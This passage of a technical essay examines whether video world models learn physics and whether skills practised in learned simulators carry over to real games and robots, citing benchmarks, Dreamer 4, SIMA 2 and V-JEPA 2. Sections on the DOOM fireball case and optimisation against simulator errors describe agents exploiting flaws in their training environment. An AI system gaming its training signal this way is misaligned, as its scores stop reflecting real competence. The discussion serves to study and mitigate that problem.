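As with the captions that Gemini writes for Genie 4, text makes these successes harder to interpret. Veo's software uses a language model to rewrite each instruction before the video model receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues treat the two models as one system and think the Sudoku solutions probably came from the language model. For three other tasks, including mazes, they checked that a language model could not reliably find the answer from the image alone. They do not list falling objects among these tasks, so the language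 model might, for instance, have added to the instruction that things fall slowly on the Moon.

Veo 3 was a large change from Veo 2, although Google released them only about half a year apart. Veo 3 solved 78% of small mazes in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2. When asked to line up all the animals in a picture, Veo 2 got the number right about as often as chance, while Veo 3 reached 93% with ten attempts. Both did worse than chance on visual analogies that involved rotation or reflection. Wiedemer and colleagues consider their results a lower bound on Veo 3's abilities because the prompt's wording strongly affects performance. In a test of symmetry, the best prompt beat the worst by 40 to 64 percentage points.

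None of the seven measured tasks tested physics, so these gains are weak evidence that the models learned physical laws. Ten attempts also help only if the user can recognise the right one, and a 78% success rate over ten attempts is compatible with a rate as low as 14% for each attempt. A user can easily check whether a path through a maze crosses a wall, but a robot that generates ten different predictions of how a glass will slide has to push the glass to find out which is right.

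### Measuring the physics in a generated video

Researchers have since started to measure motion directly. A generated video has no known length scale or reliable time scale, so they can't check whether a ball falls at the right rate in metres per second squared, but they can check ratios. A ball that starts from rest has fallen distances in the proportion 1 : 4 : 9 after one, two and three equal intervals, whatever the size of the scene and even if the whole video is in slow motion.

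*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used relationships of this kind for 40 tasks, from pendulums to melting ice, and tested eight models on a total of 1,280 generated videos. A language model that can interpret images first scored each video for consistency, such as whether the ball stayed the same ball. Tracking software then measured the motion. Consistency counts for 15% of the total score and physics for 85%, but physics counts only if consistency reaches 80 out of 100. A perfectly consistent video with entirely wrong physics therefore scores 15. The three best models scored as follows.

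| Task | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax-H3 | Cosmos 3 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water levels in connected vessels | 97.0 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
| Two charged spheres pushing apart | 98.3 | 97.2 | 15.0 |
| Pendulums with different masses | 80.4 | 72.6 | 68.2 |
| Free fall | 29.5 | 25.8 | 34.5 |
| Projectile | 29.1 | 39.0 | 17.3 |
| Collision of equal masses | 25.4 | 26.1 | 14.5 |
| Floating ice melting | 95.6 | 0.0 | 15.0 |
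| Floating ice with a stone in it melting | 15.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Average of all 40 tasks | 57.8 | 54.9 | 42.5 |

The models did surprisingly badly on free fall for such a common event. Every free-fall video passed the consistency check, yet the eight models averaged only 26.6. Without the points for consistency, the physics score is about 14 to 17 out of 100. An error as large as the tolerance set for a measurement still earns half the points, so scores this low reflect large errors. Slow-motion footage in the training data can't fully explain them, because a steady slowdown preserves the ratios. Clips that change speed partway through might explain some of it.

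The two ice tasks come close to testing whether a model has learned a law or remembered a case. When floating ice melts, the water level stays the same, because the ice already displaced its own weight of water. If a stone is frozen into the ice, the level drops. A 100-gram stone that is 2.5 times as dense as water displaces 100 millilitres while the ice holds it up, but only 40 once it lies on the bottom. Seedance scored 95.6 without the stone and 15.0 with it, and the 15.0 came entirely from consistency. A model that always kept the level steady would produce the same pattern. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a low score can also mean that the necessary event never happened in the video.

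The measurements seem sound under clean conditions. Animations that Gao and colleagues programmed to obey the laws scored 97.5 out of 100 for physics. Tracking is harder in generated videos, which may have lowered the models' scores. The scores also agreed only moderately with human opinion. Software and people ranked a pair of videos the same way 52% of the time, while people agreed with one another 57% of the time, so human judgement is also an unreliable standard for physics.

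Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, compared two objects within the same video. For example, two blocks of different mass that start together on equally steep and rough slopes should reach the bottom together. If the measured quantities are a and b, and they should be equal, the score is

S = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

None of the six models averaged more than 0.42, though all scored around 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality. A pair would score 0.42 if one block took nearly four times as long as the other. The researchers had already removed videos in which the basic motion was wrong, such as a dropped object that didn't move downwards. They also tested whether models that interpret images could spot violations of these relationships. The best was right 67% of the time, and most were close to chance. This casts doubt on benchmarks that use such models to judge physics,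 and on using Gemini to supervise Genie's worlds.

Human reviewers also find physical errors in most generated videos. In *Physion-Eval* (Du, Zou and colleagues, 2026), experts examined five leading models' recreations of real physical events. They found at least one physical glitch in 83.3% of the videos shown from an outside viewpoint and 93.5% of those shown from a participant's viewpoint, which is the view a robot's camera would have.

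These results provide a standard for judging new releases. The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi released PAN 2 on 11 November 2026. According to WAM (2026), the Emirates news agency, the model takes an opening scene and a written action, predicts how its latent state will change, and turns the prediction into video. The institute claims advanced results on physical consistency, causal coherence and four other qualities, but its announcement contains no scores. *PAN* (2025), the paper on the first version, argued that researchers should evaluate a world model as a simulator for reasoning instead of a generator of media. Outsiders can now evaluate PAN 2 that way because the institute published the model and its code under an open licence.

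### Which errors matter

Chu and colleagues define the value of a world model by the quality of the decisions it makes possible. By this standard, a driving simulator can get every bubble wrong in the foam that a lorry's wheels throw up, as long as the foam doesn't hide the road. Errors in braking are another matter. A car that slows by 7 metres per second every second needs

distance = speed² / (2 × 7)

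to stop, which is about 55 metres from 100 kilometres per hour and 93 metres from 130. If a simulator had seen nothing faster than 100 and copied the nearest case, it would stop the faster car 38 metres too early.

The simulator doesn't need the formula to avoid this mistake. If its recordings included cars braking from 100 and 140 km/h, averaging the two distances would give about 82 metres for a car at 120, compared with 79 from the formula. For driving, and probably for most housework, dense and varied recordings could therefore largely substitute for a law. Errors are more likely in conditions that few recordings contain, such as black ice or a burst tyre, and these are also the conditions for which engineers most want a simulator.

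A system meant to make scientific discoveries can't rely on its training data covering every case, because it has to predict the results of experiments that nobody has done. Chu and colleagues note that such predictions usually need testing against the world because scientists only partly understand the governing mechanisms. The orbit network's failure is serious for this purpose. Some part of an AGI must be able to find laws, but it doesn't have to be the video simulator. GPT-6 Astra wrote the rules of an unfamiliar game as a program, and a rule in that form isn't limited to the range of any training data. For example, the braking formula works as well at 500 kilometres per hour as at 50, provided its assumptions still hold.

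### Whether scale closes the gap

Kang and colleagues' results suggest that scaling up helps with familiar motion and with new combinations of familiar objects. For new combinations, they recommend adding more kinds of combination rather than just more video. Beyond the training range, they found no benefit from a hundred times as much data, and they conclude that scale alone is insufficient. They showed this only for small worlds and the network sizes they trained.

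Comparisons between model sizes are consistent with that conclusion. Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested two sizes each of Nvidia's Cosmos 2.5 and the open model Wan 2.2, and report that the larger networks were no more consistent with physics. *PhysVid* (2026) compares versions of Wan with 1.3 billion and 14 billion parameters on two tests of physical common sense. Both scored 0.24 on one test, and on the other the smaller model scored 0.61 and the larger 0.59. The paper's own model, which has only 1.7 billion parameters but receives extra physics-related input, scored 0.32 and 0.64. It followed instructions less closely than the largest model did, so part of its gain may reflect a trade-off between the two.

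Newer commercial models perform better. Seedance 2.5 scored three times as high as the weakest model in Gao and colleagues' test. But the models differ in their data, training methods and size, so the gap doesn't show which of these helped. A convincing test of scale would hold the method fixed, enlarge the network and the data separately, and measure how well the model predicts motion outside the range in its training videos. Kang and colleagues did this for coloured shapes, but no comparable test exists for Seedance or Veo.

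More video also can't supply information that the images don't contain. Kang and colleagues found that their models made mistakes when a ball and a gap differed in width by about a pixel, because the image did not show whether the ball would fit. Similarly, a full steel cup looks like an empty one until somebody lifts it. A simulator with only video of the cup can't reliably predict how far a push will move it, but a robot can find out by pushing it gently first.

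## Does skill learned inside a simulator carry over to the outside?

A robot can push a real steel cup to find out how heavy it is, but it can't spend years pushing cups. The first half of premise 4 is that it can do most of its practising in a simulator and then use the skill on a real table. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Record people or robots acting in the real environment, including their failures.
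2. Train a simulator to predict what follows each action in the recordings.
3. Let the agent act in the simulator to produce rollouts.
4. Score each rollout, for example by whether the cup ended up on its mark.
5. Adjust the policy so that actions from high-scoring rollouts become more likely.
6. Test the policy in the real environment and, if necessary, record new data there and start again.

An agent in a simulator can act, get a score and adjust millions of times, because these steps need only computers. But it learns whatever scores well in the simulator, whether or not that works outside.

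### Fireballs that never come

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber ran into this problem in their 2018 paper *World Models* (not the 2026 survey of the same name), an early demonstration of the loop. They used a level of DOOM in which monsters throw fireballs across a room and the player must dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of 750 counts as solving the level. They trained a network on 10,000 recorded games of random play to predict the next latent state and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm then searched for a good policy inside this simulator.

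One early policy moved in a way that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing in some rollouts. If a fireball began to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving. No such trick exists in the real game. The policy had reached situations unlike those in the recordings, where the simulator's predictions were wrong, and the search had favoured it because the errors helped it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case as an agent optimising against the quirks of a neural network.

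Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this problem by making the simulator less predictable. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into each prediction. At a temperature of 1, the simulator samples from the probabilities it has learned. Lower values favour the most likely outcome, and higher values make unlikely ones more common. The researchers trained agents at five temperatures and then tested each agent in 100 real games.

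| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that acted at random scored 210 in the real game, so the two agents with nearly perfect simulated scores had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fire, so the agent has nothing to dodge. The best agent trained in a simulator slightly more random than the one the network had learned. It did well even though the simulator couldn't keep track of the number of monsters, which shows that an agent can learn the right skill in a simulator that is inaccurate in many ways.

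Anyone choosing by simulated score alone would have picked the worst agent in the table. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best temperature only by testing agents in the real game.

Random errors are enough to produce this effect, because any search favours policies that the simulator overrates. Suppose 100 policies would each succeed half the time on a real table, and the simulator's estimates of their success rates are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the highest estimate will be 75%, or nearly 89% if the search covers 10,000 policies. The real rate is 50% in both cases, so searching more policies widens the gap between the best estimate and the real success rate.

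A simulator's average error on recorded data is a poor guide to how useful it will be for training, because the recordings cover situations that people or earlier policies reached. Training moves the agent towards situations where the simulator predicts the highest rewards, even where those predictions are wrong.

### Diamonds from recordings alone

Dreamer 4 is the most thorough demonstration that practice in a learned simulator can still work. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) set it the task of finding diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. An experienced human needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond. The player has to cut wood, make increasingly better tools, smelt iron and then dig.

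The data consisted of 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors, with their mouse and keyboard actions recorded 20 times a second. The diamond agent had the action labels for all of it. Training had three stages:

- One network learned to compress the frames, and another learned to predict the next latent state from the earlier ones and the player's actions.
- The predicting network then also learned to imitate the contractors on 20 tasks, such as mining logs or crafting a stone pickaxe, and to predict when a task was complete.
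- Finally, the agent practised in rollouts that began at recorded moments of play. The predictor of task completion supplied the score, and the agent made actions more likely if they led to better results than expected. A penalty kept it close to the policy it had learned by imitation.

Two of these choices limit how much the agent can exploit the simulator's errors. Starting rollouts at recorded moments keeps them near situations the simulator was trained on, and the penalty discourages tricks that no contractor ever used. Half of the training mixture consisted of passages in which a contractor completed one of the tasks. The agent learned to imitate these passages, but Hafner and colleagues excluded them from the simulator's training in the second stage, because a simulator trained mostly on successes will predict success too often.

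The researchers then tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long games of real Minecraft, each starting in a new random world with no items. They gave it a fixed sequence of 25 instructions, from mining logs to mining diamonds. The table gives the percentage of games in which each agent obtained each item.

| Item | Dreamer 4 | Imitation from the world model | Imitation from Gemma 3 | Imitation from scratch | VPT |
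|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.1 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 97.3 | 84.3 |
| Planks | 98.9 | 99.6 | 98.3 | 95.7 | 65.3 |
| Crafting table | 98.5 | 99.1 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 4.7 |
| Stick | 98.7 | 98.9 | 97.7 | 95.0 | 52.6 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 96.6 | 97.3 | 94.1 | 86.5 | 0.0 |
| Cobblestone | 95.9 | 97.2 | 91.6 | 83.9 | 6.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 90.1 | 89.4 | 76.7 | 53.8 | 0.0 |
| Iron ore | 66.7 | 62.9 | 46.3 | 26.5 | 0.1 |
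| Furnace | 58.1 | 51.1 | 42.4 | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| Iron ingot | 39.5 | 27.8 | 22.5 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Iron pickaxe | 29.0 | 16.9 | 11.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Diamond | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

VPT is an earlier OpenAI agent that imitated 270,000 hours of YouTube play, for which a program had guessed the actions. Gemma 3 is a Google model that handles text and images. The important comparison is between the first two columns of figures, because both agents started from the same world model and only Dreamer 4 then practised in it. Practice made no difference to the easy items, but it raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%. It also cut the average time to an iron pickaxe in successful games from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes.

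Imitation also worked better when it started from the world model than when it started from Gemma 3, which had received far more training. So learning to predict the game helped even before any practice, presumably because the network had learned to pick out what matters in a scene.

The diamonds are weaker evidence, since the agent found them in only seven of 1,000 games (0.7%). It found a diamond in only about one in 40 of the games in which it obtained an iron pickaxe. Still, none of the other agents found any, and two equally good agents would rarely split seven to nothing by luck alone.

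Action labels are scarce outside games, so Hafner and colleagues also trained simulators on all the video but with labels for only part of it. They scored the results on a scale where 0% is a simulator trained without labels and 100% is one trained with all of them. Ten hours of labels gave 53% on one measure of picture similarity and 75% on another. A hundred hours, or 4% of the total, gave 85% and 100%. When they supplied labels only for Minecraft's ordinary landscapes, the simulator scored 76% and 80% on the same measures in two other regions of the game, which it had seen only in unlabelled video. These tests covered predictions of 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds. Nobody trained an agent in the simulators with few labels, so it is unknown whether an agent could learn to find diamonds in one trained with 100 hours of labels.

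A human player attempted 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, inside several simulators of Minecraft. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4's simulator and five in the larger version of Oasis. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis would generate large structures nobody had built. Skills learned in Dreamer 4's simulator carried over despite its faults, which include a memory of only 9.6 seconds and inventory items that sometimes change.

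DreamerV3, an earlier agent in the series, had already found diamonds without learning from human recordings. Hafner and three colleagues described it in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), and *Nature* published a version in April 2025. DreamerV3 learned by playing the real game for 100 million steps, about 1,400 hours, while also practising in its own model of the game. Every DreamerV3 agent the team trained found diamonds, though the game gave them simplified controls for crafting. Because DreamerV3 kept returning to the real game, it could discover when a trick from its simulator failed there. Dreamer 4 couldn't do this during training, which makes its success more surprising and more relevant to robots that can't safely learn by trial and error.

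In both cases, however, "outside" means the same game the data came from. The worlds were new, but the blocks, tools and monsters behaved the same way.

### What SIMA did in Genie's worlds

Genie generates places that nobody recorded, so skill that carries over from them would support a much broader claim. Google DeepMind's SIMA Team tried this in *SIMA 2* (2025). The agent, also called SIMA 2, is built on Gemini, sees a game's screen, and controls the keyboard and mouse. It learned from human play and then from trial and error, all in games and research environments that people had programmed.

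The team first placed SIMA 2 in photorealistic worlds made by Genie 3, where it could find its way to particular places in cities and natural landscapes. They judged its success by watching it and published no success rate. The experiment also tested transfer in the opposite direction from premise 4, because SIMA 2 had learned its skill in ordinary games and used it in a generated world.

They then trained the agent inside Genie 3. It practised in urban scenes on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, while a Gemini model scored each attempt from 0 to 100. Scores rose on almost all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more. The agent also did better than before this practice on most tasks in natural scenes it had not practised in, such as walking to a red mushroom.

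This is real evidence of transfer between different scenes. But Genie 3 generated both the cities and the woods, so the agent may partly have learned to cope with quirks of Genie's output, such as the way its scenes shift when the camera turns. The tasks also mostly involved navigation, which needs much less physical accuracy than picking something up. The team already used two games that SIMA 2 had never trained on, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA. Measuring the agent's success in both games before and after its practice in Genie would have been a better test, but the team reports no such comparison.

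The same training method did work inside ASKA. SIMA 2 at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, and eventually succeeded at all of them. The method can therefore teach an agent new skills in a world with fixed rules. It is still unclear whether Genie's worlds are good enough to replace such a world.

### Predicting how well a robot will do

Robotics offers more direct tests, because researchers can repeat a simulated task with a real arm. The easiest use of a simulator is to evaluate existing policies. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team did this in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). They adapted the video generator Veo 2 to take a robot's planned movements as input, ran eight versions of a policy in it, and compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. The simulator ranked the policies accurately,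 but the success rates it predicted were lower than the real ones.

The team also changed the scenes. For one policy, the simulator predicted that extra toys on the table would hurt performance the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. Real trials gave the same order. The videos also suggested reasons for failure. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a more familiar object, a banana.

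Results from 2026 look even stronger. *RoboWorld* (2026) compared simulated success for eight policies with a leaderboard of real trials and found a correlation of 0.989, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) found 0.983 for six policies. The second test was easier in one way, because its simulator received each policy's whole sequence of actions, so the policy never had to react to generated frames. In *RoboWorld*, the policy chose each action after seeing the simulator's last prediction.

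These correlations are less impressive than they sound, because they concern averages over many attempts. In *WorldLine* (2026), the best simulator was right about whether an individual attempt would succeed only 74% of the time. Suppose a simulator is wrong in 26% of cases, whatever the policy does. A policy with a real success rate of p will then appear to succeed at a rate of

0.74p + 0.26(1 − p) = 0.26 + 0.48p

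A policy that really succeeds 80% of the time will appear to succeed 64% of the time in the simulator, and one that really succeeds 40% of the time will appear to succeed 45% of the time. Given enough attempts, the correlation between real and simulated success rates would approach 1, although the simulator is wrong about one attempt in four. Such a simulator is good for choosing between policies but poor for deciding whether one of them is safe to use.

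Each simulator's errors also tend to lean in one direction, but that direction varies between simulators. The Veo system underestimated success rates, while *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports scores slightly above the real ones. *DreamTrue* (2026) attributes some overestimation to simulators often showing a successful grasp when the gripper has missed. The line fitted to its baseline simulator's predictions implies that a policy that always failed would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. Further training, meant to make the video follow the robot's actions more faithfully, removed nearly all of this bias and cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. These errors were measured against a conventional simulator, not real robots.

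False successes do more harm in training than in evaluation. They add a few points to a policy's evaluation score, but a policy that trains on them learns to repeat actions that actually fail.

### Robots that practised in generated video

Even so, several robots have improved by practising in generated video. In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) started with a policy that had learned by imitating human-guided demonstrations. They then had it practise in a video model trained on robot data, and used GPT-4o to judge from the frames whether each attempt had succeeded. For comparison, they trained another copy in SIMPLER, a conventional simulator built to resemble the same robot. They tested every policy on a real arm, with 50 trials per task.

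| Task | Imitation only | Practice in a conventional simulator | Practice in generated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the aubergine in the sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the aubergine in the basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

Averaged over the four tasks, success rose from 28.5% to 67.5% with practice in generated video and to 45% with practice in the conventional simulator. Video practice did better even though it did not include the test tasks, while the conventional simulator included copies of the test set-ups. The eighteenfold improvement that Sharma and colleagues mention is accurate for the sink but depends on a starting rate of 4%.

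They also tried using the video model only to generate more examples to imitate, and trained the original policy on the successful ones. This gave an average of about 29%, practically no improvement. The benefit therefore came from trial and error, which, unlike copying successes, also uses failed attempts to teach the agent which of its usual movements to avoid.

*WEVO* (2026) suggests why video did better even though a conventional simulator has exact rules. In that study, robots also did better after practice in a video model than in a conventional simulator, which the paper attributes to small differences between the simulator's pictures and what the robot's cameras see. A policy can exploit these differences just as Ha and Schmidhuber's agent exploited faulty physics. During training, success in the video model rose along with success on the real robot, while success in the conventional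 simulator stayed level or fell.

*WEVO* also compared practice in a video model with practice on the robot itself, using the same real recordings for both. Learning directly from the robot gave an average success rate of 48% over three tasks. The best method that used the video model averaged 75%, because the recordings made another 480 simulated attempts possible. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 20 trials per task, but two other studies also found gains. In *WorldSample* (2026), adding generated experience to a real robot's own practice raised average success over five tasks from 56% to 82%. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), practice with feedback from a world model raised average success over four tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%.

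So skill carries over for short tabletop tasks, provided the simulator was trained on data from the same kind of robot. *WorldSample* reports that its video model performed poorly before it was trained on data from the target robot. None of these studies tested a robot in a very different kind of place from the one it practised in, such as a stranger's kitchen.

### Nothing inside the simulator corrects it

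The general objection to training in generated worlds is that they contain no ground truth. A real robot that underestimates the weight of a cup will soon discover the error by lifting it. But if a simulator treats a heavy cup as light, an agent can practise there indefinitely without discovering the mistake, and will only become more skilled at handling light cups.

The Waymo World Model shows why people build such simulators despite this. Waymo (2026) adapted Genie 3 to produce camera images and laser scans, so that its driving software can practise for events its cars have almost never met, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Engineers can also change what the car did in a recorded drive and see what might have followed. But no recorded drive shows how an elephant reacts to a Waymo car, so nobody can check that part of the simulation directly. Waymo reports that its software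 has driven billions of miles in virtual worlds, but gives no measurement of how practice in the new simulator changes its driving on real roads.

One response is to keep mixing in real data. For difficult tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repeating the whole loop, with each new policy run in the real environment to collect new recordings. If the policy has learned a trick that works only in the simulator, the recordings will show it failing, and the next simulator can be trained on them. *WEVO* and *WorldSample* both depend on real recordings in this way. The method can't correct errors about events that the robot never encounters, or that destroy the robot the first time they happen.

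Engineers can also penalise uncertain predictions by training several simulators on the same recordings and measuring how much they disagree. Suppose the simulators predict an average success rate of 0.75 for a gentle push of the cup, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.90 for a violent push, with a standard deviation of 0.30. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 0.70 for the gentle push and 0.60 for the violent one, so the agent prefers the gentle push. Ha and Schmidhuber judged that estimates of uncertainty help to some extent but don't fully solve the problem. Simulators trained on the same data can share a mistake, and the penalty misses it because they agree. For example, if each had seen only balls slower than 4 metres per second, they might all slow faster balls to that speed.

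Dreamer 4's penalty for departing from human behaviour is cruder but doesn't require estimates of where the simulators are unreliable. However, it makes the agent less likely to discover a good strategy that no human used.

The last reply is to test the finished policy outside, which settles the matter when tests are easy to run and failures are harmless. But showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Having tested the simulator on earlier policies isn't enough either. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator that ranks familiar policies correctly may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits an artefact of the simulator, and training tends to produce such policies.

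Simulators are easier to trust when used to look for danger. The Gemini Robotics Team generated scenes containing hazards, watched for unsafe behaviour, and reproduced some of it with real robots. A false alarm leads to one extra test. If the simulator misses a danger, nothing prompts a test, so the method can reveal problems but can't show that a policy is safe.

### What would support an unlimited curriculum

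The SIMA Team suggests that an agent could keep learning forever, because Genie can always generate another world and Gemini can always propose another task. Whether this would work depends on how much the worlds differ. Suppose a generator can produce 1,000 kinds of situation, all equally likely. After 5,000 worlds, an agent will have met about 993 of them, so the next 5,000 worlds can add only about seven more.

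More practice in a familiar world can still be useful. Chess players can improve for years even though the rules don't change, but they practise with the correct rules. In a simulator with slightly wrong rules, further practice eventually improves the agent's play only in the simulator, as with the fireballs. To learn new facts about the real world, the agent needs new data from it.

Another limit is how long a generated world lasts. Subscribers can explore a Genie world for one to three minutes, but finding a diamond in Minecraft takes about 20 minutes. Dreamer 4 worked around its simulator's short memory by starting rollouts from many points in recorded games, including late ones. That isn't possible in a newly generated world, which has no recorded games.

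A convincing experiment would train copies of one agent in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 generated worlds, then test them in places the generator did not help make, such as unfamiliar games and real kitchens. Programs or people would judge success, rather than the model that scored the practice. Another copy would use the same amount of computing power to train on existing games and recordings, to show whether generated worlds add anything that ordinary training does not. If success outside kept rising with each tenfold increase, for handling objects as well as for navigation, the claim that skill carries over would have real support. *SIMA 2* has so far tested one agent, trained in one set of Genie worlds, in another set of Genie worlds.

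## Planning with abstract predictions instead of generated video

Dreamer 4 used its model of Minecraft only for practice. After training, it chose actions with its policy, without predicting where each one would lead. An agent can also keep its model after training and use it to search for each next action. It can then pursue a new goal without further training, because only the target of the search changes. It can also use each new camera image to correct its last prediction. Premise 4 could therefore hold even where practice in generated worlds fails, provided the agent can search its predictions fast enough.

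Video models are too slow for a robot that compares hundreds of possible movements, because they generate a video of each one. JEPA, the design LeCun favours, predicts only the latent state that each movement would lead to.

### How a JEPA learns, and how it can cheat

A JEPA for control has an encoder, which turns an image into a latent state, and a predictor, which takes the present latent state and an action and estimates the next latent state. Training compares the estimate with the encoder's output for the real next image:

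loss = ‖predictor(encoder(image now), action) − encoder(next image)‖²

The bars denote the distance between two latent states, which are lists of numbers. Because only these states are compared, the encoder can leave out details that the predictor would never get right.

The same freedom lets the network minimize its loss without learning anything useful. If the encoder outputs zero for every image and the predictor outputs zero for every action, the loss is zero, the best possible score. But a cup on the table and a cup on the floor then have the same latent state, so the robot appears to have already reached every goal. A model that predicts pixels can't reach zero loss this way, because its target is the actual next frame, which the network can't change.

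Designers have two main ways to prevent this collapse. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) takes the target from a second encoder whose weights are a slow running average of the first encoder's, and training never adjusts the target to suit the prediction. LeJEPA, a later version by Randall Balestriero and LeCun, instead requires the latent states of different images to spread out in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution in every direction. A constant output fails this requirement because it has no spread.

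### One planning cycle

V-JEPA 2-AC, the version that controls a robot arm, receives a picture of the goal, such as a cup standing in a new place. It then repeats the following cycle:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal picture into latent states.
2. The planner draws several hundred candidate movements at random.
3. The predictor estimates the latent state after each one, and the planner measures how far that state is from the goal's.
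4. The planner keeps the best candidates, centres its next random draws on them, and repeats the search for several rounds.
5. The arm carries out the first movement of the best plan, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle starts again.

If the hand is 20 centimetres from its target, and three candidates would move it 5 centimetres closer, 9 centimetres closer and 4 centimetres farther away, the predicted distances are 15, 11 and 24 centimetres. The search will then draw new candidates clustered around the second, which has the smallest predicted distance. Real latent distances have no unit, but the search works the same way.

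Planning again after each movement compensates for many errors. In one reaching test, the movement with the smallest predicted distance to the goal was in the right direction but only about half as long as needed. A robot that followed this plan without checking again would stop halfway, but if it looks again, it can plan another movement.

### V-JEPA 2 on a real arm

Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, without any record of actions. It learned by predicting the latent states of hidden parts of the video. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on under 62 hours of recordings of a Franka robot arm, including failed attempts. Each action was a change in the gripper's position, orientation or opening.

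They tested the system without further training in two laboratories that do not appear in the robot data. The comparison system, Octo, is a policy trained to imitate recorded robot actions, and it also accepts goal images. Each figure in the table comes from 20 trials.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
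| Move a cup already in the gripper | 75% | 15% |
| Move a box already in the gripper | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

This is direct evidence for premise 4, though only for short tasks. It also supports LeCun's idea that a machine can learn most of what it needs by watching and then add a little practice. The success rates are rough. The arm succeeded more often at placing the box than at grasping it, even though placing it requires a grasp, so the trials must have differed in difficulty or in the help the robot received.

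For pick-and-place tasks, people helped the robot by giving it a picture of the object in the gripper and another of the object near its destination, along with the final goal. They also fixed how many steps it should spend on each goal. The robot had to work out the movements, but it did not have to discover that it needed to pick up the object first.

The researchers also adapted Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, to plan on the same task in one of the laboratories. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC. At those speeds, planning the 18 steps of pick-and-place takes 72 minutes with Cosmos and about five with V-JEPA 2-AC. V-JEPA 2-AC placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 50%, while Cosmos never placed either. On the separate task of grasping the box, both succeeded in only 20% of trials.

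V-JEPA 2-AC also examined ten times as many candidates in each round, so it evaluated about 150 times as many per second. Not all of this advantage comes from avoiding pixels, because Cosmos itself works on compressed frames and the version Assran and colleagues used has seven billion parameters, against 300 million for V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor. A smaller video generator would have been a closer match. Both systems looked only one step ahead, so the comparison tested fast short-range prediction more than planning.

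The model was also sensitive to the camera's position. The robot's commands give directions relative to its base, which is often out of view, so the model has to infer from the image which way is "forward". Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked for all the experiments.

### When a latent state matches the world

A planner that minimises distance between latent states needs those distances to reflect how much the underlying states of the world differ. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that they do in certain worlds. In its setup, an unknown process turns hidden variables, such as the angles of a robot's joints, into images. LeJEPA is trained on pairs of images from nearby moments to give both images in a pair similar latent states, while keeping the overall distribution of latent states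 Gaussian.

The theorem assumes that the hidden variables are independent of one another, that their distribution stays the same over time, and that each changes by a rule plus independent noise. For the main result, the variables are also Gaussian. If z is a variable's value now and z′ its value a moment later, then

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two moments. Under these assumptions, the best possible encoder recovers all the hidden variables up to a rotation or reflection. For an arm with two joints, each number in the latent state may be a mixture of both angles. But rotating a map doesn't change the distances on it, so two poses are as far apart in the latent state as in the true variables.

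The Gaussian case is special because every nonlinear distortion of z lowers the correlation between the two moments. A feature that is linear in z has a correlation of ρ, a purely quadratic feature has ρ², and a purely cubic one has ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. If 80% of a feature's variation is linear and 20% is quadratic, its correlation is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882, less than the 0.9 of a linear feature. An encoder that makes pairs as similar as possible therefore has to remove the quadratic part.

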